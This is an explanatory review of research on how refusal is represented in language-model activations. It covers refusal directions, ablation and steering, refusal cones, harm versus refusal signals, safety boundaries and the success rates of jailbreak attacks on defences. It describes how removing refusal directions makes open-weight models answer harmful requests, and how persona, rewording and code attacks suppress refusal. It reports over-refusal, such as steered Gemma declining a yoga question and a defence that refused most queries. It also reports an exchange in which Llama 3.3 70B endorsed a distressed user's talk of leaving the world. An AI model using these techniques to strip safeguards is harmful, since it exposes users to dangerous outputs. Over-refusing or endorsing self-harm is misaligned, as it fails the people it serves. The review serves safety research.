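# The geometry of refusal and aligned behaviour in language models, and how well post-training holds under pressure

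## What would it mean for refusal to occupy a region of a model?

A large language model is a program that extends a text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. Further training makes the models behind chat assistants answer questions, keep a steady and helpful manner, and turn down requests for help with serious harm. Researchers call this last behaviour *refusal*. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model answer when it would normally refuse.

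Much of the research on why jailbreaks work uses geometric terms, such as a direction that controls refusal, a boundary around safe behaviour or a basin of safe models. These terms can refer to quite different objects, so anyone who claims that refusal occupies a region has to specify which space the region is in, what shape it has and what counts as being inside it.

### From text to activations

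A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

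$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The vector at one layer for one token is called an *activation*. The model converts the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Every layer adds to the same stream, so information from an early layer can stay there for later layers to use. Anyone with the model's weights can read or change the stream partway through, so most work on the geometry of refusal uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers usually read the stream at the last tokens of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request.

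### What post-training adds

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model only to predict the next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how a pretrained model and a post-trained model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, gives the right name, then adds stray dates and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of the presidency, and stops.

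Post-training covers everything after pretraining that shapes how the model behaves. Five methods come up again and again:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, token by token.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between responses, then trains the language model to write responses that score well.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses directly, without a separate reward model.
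- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation and preference in one stage, by adding to the SFT objective a term that favours the better response of each pair.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

The methods differ in the information they give a model about harm. SFT supplies responses to copy. The preference methods also supply responses to avoid, which Lambert counts among their advantages. A reward for correct mathematics carries no information about harm.

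Lambert also describes an "elicitation" view of post-training, in which training mostly draws out behaviour the base model could already produce, though Lambert expects this to hold only for lighter training recipes. If this view is even partly right, the model can still produce harmful replies after post-training, and the aligned replies are a favoured subset of what it can produce, so the idea of a region is a natural one to try.

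### Behaviour, activations and weights

In terms of behaviour, the region is the set of conversations to which the model gives an aligned response. A conversation leaves the region when the model's reply is harmful, whether through a deliberate jailbreak or by accident. Ordinary users can act on a model only through conversation. But conversations have no built-in measure of distance. Two prompts that differ by one word may get opposite treatment, and two that mean the same thing may share no words. The region is therefore only a set until someone chooses how to measure the distance between conversations.

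Activations are vectors, so we can measure the distances and angles between them. Here the region is the set of activations, at some layer, from which the model goes on to refuse or otherwise behave well. A prompt can produce an activation outside this region, and so can a researcher who edits the activations while the model runs. Editing can produce activations that no text would, so a region mapped this way may not match the part that prompts can reach.

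The weights are the billions of numbers that training sets, and a single point in weight space is an entire model. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, nudged the weights of four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions. Safety held near the original model and then collapsed almost like a step, and they named the safe neighbourhood the "safety basin". Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, define it as

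$$\mathcal{B} = \{\theta : S(\theta) \le S_{\text{threshold}},\ \theta \text{ connected to } \theta_{\text{align}}\},$$

where $\theta$ is a full set of weights, $\theta_{\text{align}}$ is the aligned model and $S$ is the share of harmful requests that succeed. "Connected" means that one can travel from the aligned model to $\theta$ without losing safety on the way. Further training can carry a model out of the basin. A conversation can't, since it leaves the weights alone.

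Evidence about one of these spaces does not settle what is true of the others. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares two groups of earlier findings. Removing one direction from the residual stream stops a model refusing, which suggests that refusal has a compact representation. But freezing the parameters that appear to carry safety does not keep a model safe through fine-tuning. Refusal could therefore have a simple structure in activations without being confined to a distinct part of the weights.

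### Directions, and how to move along them

The basic tool in activation space is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x), \qquad r = \frac{d}{\|d\|}.$$

$H$ is the harmful set, $N$ the harmless set, and $h(x)$ the activation for request $x$. Dividing $d$ by its length gives a unit vector $r$, the *refusal direction*. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind, computed a candidate direction at every layer for each of several positions after the request, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on 32 further requests of each kind.

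*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes the difference between average activations on prompts the model refused and prompts it did not refuse, instead of contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. The two methods agree only to the extent that the model refuses all the harmful prompts and no others. Both find what differs between two sets of prompts, but an intervention is needed to show that the difference is involved in refusal.

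Four operations use $r$:

- The projection, $r^\top h$, is how far the activation $h$ reaches along $r$.
- Cosine similarity, $r^\top h / \|h\|$, is the same quantity with the length of $h$ divided out, so it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle. It also serves to compare directions with each other, as when *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal.
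- Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
- Directional ablation replaces $h$ with $h - (r^\top h)\,r$, which removes the part along $r$ and keeps the rest.

For a two-dimensional example, let $h = (2, 1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The projection is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$, and the cosine similarity is $2.0/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. Ablation subtracts $2.0\,r = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection on $r$ is zero. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$ and raises the projection to 5.0. Steering with $\alpha = -3$ would instead lower it from 2.0 to −1.0, whereas ablation always sets it to zero.

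Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and every token, so that it never reappears, and steer with it at a single layer. If ablation stops a model from refusing harmful requests and steering makes it refuse harmless ones, the direction has a causal role in refusal. The debate about the shape of refusal began with their claim that a single direction does both.

### What shape could the region have?

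The simplest candidate is one side of a flat boundary: every activation whose projection on $r$ exceeds some threshold. Mathematicians call this a half-space.

A cone depends on angle as well. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, give a point $z$ the score

$$s(z) = (z - a)^\top \varphi - \|z - a\| \cos\alpha,$$

where $a$ is the tip of the cone, the unit vector $\varphi$ its axis and $\alpha$ its opening angle, measured from the axis. The point lies inside when the score is positive. At 90 degrees the cosine vanishes and the cone flattens into a half-space. The refusal cone of Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, is a different object, a set of directions and not of activations. It contains every combination $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n$ of perpendicular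 unit vectors $b_i$ with weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ (not all zero), and each direction in it is supposed to control refusal.

A region can also be closed on all sides, like a ball, as *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) proposes. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses an intersection of half-spaces, the set of points that satisfy $\varphi_k^\top f \le \xi_k$ for every $k$ from 1 to $K$, where $f$ is a vector of features computed from the activation. The region could also be a range along one axis, where the activation's projection onto the axis must lie between two values and its other components are unrestricted. The Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default assistant character, is a natural candidate for this kind of region.

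The two-dimensional example can distinguish all five. Let $s = (0.8, -0.6)$ be the sideways direction, perpendicular to $r$, so that $h = 2r + s$. Each region in the table contains $h$, but moving $h$ has a different effect for each one.

| Region | Bounded? | Add $3r$ | Add $2s$ | Triple $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-space: projection on $r$ at least 1.5 | No | Inside | Inside | Inside |
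| Cone: within 45° of $r$, tip at the origin | No | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Closed region: within 3 of the origin | Yes | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Two half-spaces: at least 1.5 on $r$, at most 2 on $s$ | No | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Range: projection on $r$ between 1.5 and 4 | No | Outside | Inside | Outside |

Only the closed region is necessarily bounded in every direction. An intersection of half-spaces can also be bounded, but in $d$ dimensions it needs at least $d + 1$ flat faces. A few dozen faces placed directly in a residual stream of several thousand dimensions would leave the region open in most directions.

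These tests are harder to interpret on real models. Gao and colleagues shift activations by a set distance in a random direction and watch when refusal fails. The test is sound in principle. In thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to $r$, so the shift should barely move an activation towards a flat boundary, but it would take the activation out of a closed region in any direction. However, a big enough shift also breaks the model, so refusal may fail only because the model outputs nonsense. Wollschläger and colleagues note the same limit for cones. A cone extends forever in theory, but very large multiples of a direction make the model degenerate. Tripling an activation is also a weak test because most models normalise the length of each activation before a layer uses it.

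The number of faces depends partly on the coordinates. Uehara and colleagues fitted half-spaces to 14 categories of harmful text, using activations from Qwen2-1.5B. With random starting faces, the best number ranged from 5 to 25 depending on the category. After they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few active features out of many, two faces were best for 10 of the 14 categories. Their cones, trained naively, widened to 90 degrees and became half-spaces. These shapes are also classifiers trained on labelled text, so they locate the boundary between safe and unsafe text, which may not be where the model starts refusing.

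These proposals are also easy to compare wrongly, because they put different things inside the region and could all be right at once. In Gao and colleagues' account, the region holds harmful requests that the model recognises as harmful, and a jailbreak moves a request out of it. Chen and colleagues place safe text inside and harmful text beyond the faces. Uehara and colleagues draw their cones around the unsafe examples.

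### Refusal is only part of aligned behaviour

A model can respond safely without refusing. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, found a relatively high number of responses that were neither harmful nor refusals. In one, Phi-4 answered a question about intercepting network traffic by saying that this is illegal without authorisation and explaining how to protect a network against it.

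A model can also do harm when there is nothing to refuse. In *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), another language model plays a distressed user in a long exchange with Llama 3.3 70B. The user grows attached to Llama, says they no longer want to talk to anyone else, and then speaks of leaving the world behind. Llama endorses this. The user never asked for anything forbidden, so even a perfect refusal mechanism would not have been triggered. A good reply would have recognised the emergency and encouraged the user to seek help from other people. A region of refusal and a region of aligned behaviour may overlap, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

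### Measuring robustness

The standard measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests, usually under attack, to which the model gives a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of 0% but is useless, so evaluations also need to measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. For this model, it is 100%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as well as full ones, and finds consistently more over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, than on ordinary user prompts. The measured rate therefore depends a good deal on which harmless prompts are used.

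*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested defences for a system that answers questions from a library of building rules to which an attacker has added false documents. Six of seven configurations met the target for limiting attack success. The defence at the answering stage met it by refusing most queries, which lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 58 to 74 points.

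Deciding whether a response is a refusal takes some care. Many studies search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Peng and colleagues did this, and their detector counted a pretrained Llama 2 model's responses as refusals because the model was repeating the safety instructions in its prompt. Arditi and colleagues therefore add a second score, from a separate model that judges whether the response is harmful. Phrase searches also work less well on some newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) notes that Qwen 3 opens its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it will refuse.

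The last distinction is between fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed attack replays prompts prepared in advance, perhaps against another model. An *adaptive attack* generates new prompts against the model and defence being tested. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) ran both on Llama-3.1-8B with 300 harmful requests. One defence, the self-reminder, states a safety obligation in the prompt; another, spotlighting, tells the model to treat part of the prompt as data and not as instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded at similar rates, 8.0% against the self-reminder and 7.0% against spotlighting, but adaptive attacks succeeded at 16.3% and 31.3%. Anyone choosing from the fixed results could easily have picked spotlighting, which the adaptive attacks beat about twice as often. A layered defence did better on Llama, where attack success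 rose from 4.0% under fixed attacks to 11.7% under adaptive ones, but on Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 9.7% to 45.0%.

The result of an adaptive attack is still only a lower limit on what an attacker can do. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that where it reports zero successes, its particular search found none, but another random start or a longer search might.

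## Is refusal controlled by one direction or by several?

Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, and tested this on 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later researchers have reproduced the basic effect on several other models, but they disagree about whether this direction is the only one and whether it represents refusal or something else.

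### The case for a single direction

Chat models use a template that puts a few fixed tokens between the end of each request and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from these tokens and chose one that controlled refusal while affecting other behaviour as little as possible.

In the removal test, the researchers ablated the direction and gave each model 100 harmful requests. The original models refused nearly all of them, while the ablated models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the addition test, the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models started refusing those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, and its output described the information as potentially dangerous.

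Ablation might stop refusals by damaging a model, so they also measured general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (tests of knowledge, science and school mathematics) changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

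The evidence that this direction is necessary for refusal is weaker for Llama 2. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the ablated 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. For the 70B model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something other than this direction can apparently keep Llama 2 from giving harmful answers. Qwen 7B showed no such protection, with harmful answers to 74.8% of requests without its system prompt and 79.2% with it.

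Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They tested no proprietary models, and they note that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their method selects one direction per model and then tests it, so it can't rule out other directions that would pass the same tests.

Replications have mostly confirmed that the direction matters. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, ablated it in Llama-3.1-8B and cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, carries information between tokens without the attention that transformers use. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal representation into Falcon-Mamba's activations, where it still controls refusal. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on attention.

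### A cone of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They began by stating two properties that such a direction must have:

- *Monotonic scaling*: the probability of refusal rises steadily as the amount added along the direction increases, and falls as it decreases.
- *Surgical ablation*: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, and leaves its behaviour on harmless requests alone.

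They turned these properties into a loss with three parts, and adjusted $r$ to minimise it while keeping the model's weights fixed:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\text{ablate}(r)}(p_{\text{harm}}),\, t_{\text{answer}}\big) + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\text{add}(\alpha r)}(p_{\text{safe}}),\, t_{\text{refusal}}\big) + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{ablate}(r)}(p_{\text{safe}}),\, f(p_{\text{safe}})\big).$$

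Here $f$ is the model, and the subscripts mark the intervention. CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a target text high probability. The ablation term is low when the ablated model answers a harmful request, and the addition term is low when the steered model refuses a harmless one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The KL term penalises any change that ablation makes to the model's responses to harmless requests. The $\lambda$ weights set how much each term counts.

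The optimised directions had fewer side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised one lowered it to 51.4. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. So part of the damage Arditi and colleagues measured probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from losing refusal itself.

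The same method can find a refusal cone, the set of non-negative combinations of perpendicular unit vectors $b_i$. The cone excludes negative weights because a negative weight on any $b_i$ would counteract refusal along that axis. At each step the algorithm computes the loss for the $b_i$ and for random directions between them, updates the $b_i$, and makes them perpendicular again.

To illustrate what belonging to the cone means, suppose a toy model refuses whenever an activation's projections on $b_1$ and $b_2$ add up to more than 1.2. A harmless request has projections (0, 0) and a harmful one has (1, 1), so the model refuses only the harmful one. Now take $r = 0.6b_1 + 0.8b_2$ and $s = 0.8b_1 - 0.6b_2$. They are perpendicular, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, but only $r$ is in the cone, because $s$ has a negative weight on $b_2$.

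| Direction | In the cone? | Harmful request after ablation | Harmless request after adding 3 × direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $b_1$ | Yes | Sum 1.00: answers | Sum 3.0: refuses |
| $b_2$ | Yes | Sum 1.00: answers | Sum 3.0: refuses |
| $r$ | Yes | Sum 0.04: answers | Sum 4.2: refuses |
| $s$ | No | Sum 1.96: refuses | Sum 0.6: answers |

A direction perpendicular to a refusal direction therefore may or may not control refusal. The directions $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular and both control refusal, whereas $s$ is perpendicular to $r$ and does not control it. The toy model also has only one rule for refusing. Every direction in its cone works by changing the same sum, which is a projection onto $b_1 + b_2$, up to a constant. So a model can have a cone of refusal directions and still decide whether to refuse by a single projection.

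Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. They tested each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. Some of these directions worked much less well as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. This may be because small models have less room for separate directions. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

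### Are the directions independent?

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. When they ablated either one, the other grew weaker in later layers. Ablating one direction can't change the projection onto a perpendicular one at the same layer, but later layers mix the two.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

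$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big),$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation after the ablation of $\mu$ there and in all earlier layers. In words, removing either direction leaves the other just as strongly present. To find such directions, they added a penalty for any change in these cosines to the loss.

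Several directions passed, and ablating any of them produced far more harmful answers than ablating a random direction, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together steadily increased the effect, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not bring the same gain. Prompt text optimised to suppress one of the new directions got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction.

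This is the best evidence that refusal has several separate parts, but it is weaker evidence for several separate decisions, because directions that don't disturb each other can still contribute to the same decision, as $b_1$ and $b_2$ do in the toy model. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions on the same target responses, which they say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

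In some newer models, ablating one direction is clearly not enough to stop refusals. Thomas Winninger's *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* fits a non-linear classifier to harmful and harmless requests, then extracts the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered under ablation, without a jailbreak.

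| Model | Unmodified | Difference in means | Three extracted directions | Five extracted directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Ablating up to ten random directions did not reduce refusal in the 8B and 14B models, so the extra directions do contribute to refusal. Even so, five directions did not account for most of the 14B model's refusals. Size can't fully explain the pattern, although Winninger attributes it to size. Qwen 2.5 7B is nearly as large as Qwen 3 8B, yet ablating one direction was enough to overcome its refusals, as it was for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that Arditi and colleagues tested. It may matter more that Qwen 3 models reason at length before they answer.

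The extra directions also do not form a refusal cone as Wollschläger and colleagues define it, because removing them affects refusal but adding them does not reliably cause it. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the main direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second caused a few such refusals and then turned the output into nonsense, and adding the others did little or nothing. Winninger allows that an implementation mistake could explain the difference between removing and adding directions.

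### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. A request may be incomplete, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

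In Gemma, directions from different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or more, so the differences between categories are not sampling noise.

It is harder to tell from these numbers how much the categories share. For most of them, Joad and colleagues subtracted averages over a common pool of harmless requests. In thousands of dimensions, subtracting one vector from two others gives differences with a cosine of about 0.5 even when all three vectors are unrelated, if their lengths are similar. The token position also matters. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that activations just before the reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models. In three of those models, chance alone could produce cosines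 of 0.4 to 0.5 at that position.

Interventions are more informative. Joad and colleagues built a test of 200 requests on which the unsteered models refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering along any of the 11 directions in Gemma raised both rates to between 92% and 100%, so no direction made the model refuse only the harmful requests. Steering this strongly makes the model refuse almost everything, so the directions look more alike than they might under weaker steering. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which barely changed either rate.

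Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much broader effect, turning 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests into non-refusals, depending on the model. In the same pooled test, removing the safety direction alone converted only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma. This is hard to reconcile with the near-complete loss of safety refusals elsewhere in the same work, so the exact effect sizes deserve some caution.

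Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. They found a small core of features that recurred across the categories and many others that appeared in only one or a few. Steering with ten refusal features produced much the same trade-off as steering with the original directions, while steering with random features had a much weaker effect.

A short calculation shows how one control and many directions can coexist. Let each category's direction be $c + t_i$, where $c$ is the shared core and $t_i$ the part specific to category $i$, all of length 1 and perpendicular. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5. Steering by the same amount along either one moves the activation equally far along $c$, so both make the model refuse. But ablating category 1's direction from an activation $c + t_2$ leaves

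$$\tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}t_1 + t_2,$$

which still contains half of the core and all of category 2's own part. Ablating the average of all 11 directions removes the core completely. This reproduces the main pattern in the experiments. Steering works along any category's direction, ablation transfers poorly between categories, and a mixed direction does better. It doesn't show that real models are this tidy.

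The parts outside the core seem to affect how a model refuses. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma cite its own limitations in every classified refusal. With most safety directions, its refusals mainly cited ethical or legal grounds. The effect was weaker in Llama, where even the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety language.

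Over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests, may need to be handled separately from correct refusal. Maskey and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to do ordinary tasks on sensitive text, such as translating a sentence about a dangerous chemical. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17, and over-refusals differed from task to task. Ablating the general refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than over-refusals, so it is a poor way to reduce over-refusal. Steering chosen separately for each task eliminated over-refusals and preserved more of the correct refusals.

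### Is the structure curved?

The work described so far uses straight directions. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is non-linear. They compressed the activations of six models, none larger than about 3 billion parameters, with one linear method (PCA) and two non-linear ones (t-SNE and UMAP). They then scored the separation between harmful and harmless requests on a scale where 0 means none and −1 means very strong separation. The best PCA scores ran from −0.40 to −0.51, and the best UMAP scores from −0.65 to −0.89. Harmful requests also split into smaller clusters in some layers.

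This is weak evidence that refusal itself is curved. UMAP and t-SNE keep neighbouring points together, so they tend to produce tight clusters whatever the model does with the activations. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and may differ in style as well as harm. Nobody intervened on the clusters to see whether refusal changed. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* also reports that a linear classifier on the full activations of Llama-3.1-8B ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, so a straight boundary can separate them, though curved structure may still matter for refusal.

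### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated this by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last template token before the reply. They had noticed that models refuse much less often without the template tokens after the request, which suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

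Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart except where the model makes mistakes. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the chat template, which follows the request, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. When it wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations were closer to those for harmless requests at the first position and to those for refused requests at the second. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to track harmfulness, while those at the end of the template seem to track refusal. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

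Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish the two directions. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". A model answers "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

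In the bomb example, strengthening the refusal direction made the model deny the harm. This is odd if the direction represents a judgement that the request is harmful, but makes more sense if it promotes words of refusal. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in a shallower way, by eliciting refusal words directly.

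If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a jailbreak could lower the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal alone. The model would comply even though its activations still represented the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found this for some jailbreaks. They built a detector from the harmfulness signal, and on Qwen 2 it caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

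Other jailbreaks work differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness signals during successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that assign the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Attacks that disguise a request as code lowered both. Attacks that reword the request lowered the harmfulness signal but raised the refusal signal, and still succeeded. A high projection on the refusal direction at the layer measured is evidently not enough to make the model refuse.

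Chua and colleagues found the same general structure in five model families, but how far the harmfulness and refusal directions separate depends on the layer. In Llama they are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared a multilingual model's harm direction with the change in its activations when it refuses. The two were almost perpendicular at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. Harm was detectable in the middle layers, while the change in activations was largest in the late layers.

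The evidence is less settled on whether recognising harm causes refusal. Zhao and colleagues triggered refusals by adding the harmfulness direction. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), strengthening a harm-recognition direction made models read ambiguous text as harmful but did not make them refuse more, even at extreme strengths. The two studies used different kinds of prompt and extracted their directions differently, so both findings could be right.

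Reblitz-Richardson tested how refusal depends on moral content in OLMo-3 7B by copying parts of activations between matched requests. Copying more of the activity related to moral content kept increasing the effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at the level produced by copying a single harm direction. This supports the view that refusal depends on harm specifically, at least in this model. The test used only 42 pairs of requests, and in Llama-3.1-8B refusal depended on moral content more broadly.

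The harm signal can also return after a jailbreak has succeeded. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. For the persona and rewording attacks, the harmfulness and refusal signals were both strong again, at about the level of an openly harmful reply, yet the model kept answering. Measuring the refusal direction only at the end of the prompt would have missed this.

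## Does refusal have a boundary that can be measured and enforced?

A refusal direction shows which way to push an activation, but not how far the activation can move before the model stops refusing. A measured boundary would give that distance, and a defence could then keep activations on the right side of it while the model runs. Researchers have tried this with two quite different regions, one containing activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and the other containing activations from safe text.

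### A cluster of refused requests

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test of a closed region. They collected 32,507 prompts: 20,000 harmless instructions, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreak prompts from seven attack methods. They ran these through Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model built on Llama, and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token. They then mapped each layer's activations in two dimensions, using a method designed to preserve the distances between points.

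The harmful requests clustered together, and most of the jailbreak prompts lay outside the cluster, starting in the early layers. Gao and colleagues call the edge of the cluster the *safety boundary* and say that a jailbreak has to cross it.

They also conclude from the maps that no flat boundary separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but a two-dimensional map can't establish this. Vicuna's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and points that overlap on a map may be easy to separate in the full space, as they were for the linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B.

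The maps also change with the number of prompts. In one layer, the jailbreaks appeared between the harmful and harmless requests with 60 prompts of each type, but gathered on the harmful side with 500 of each. Gao and colleagues use this to criticise earlier studies, most of which used about 100 prompts or fewer, but it is also in tension with their own claim that jailbreaks leave the harmful cluster.

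For a more exact measure, they drew a ball around 80% of the harmful activations at each layer. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside it. But the ball also leaves out the other 20% of the ordinary harmful requests, and Vicuna refuses nearly all of those, so lying outside the ball is not enough to make the model comply.

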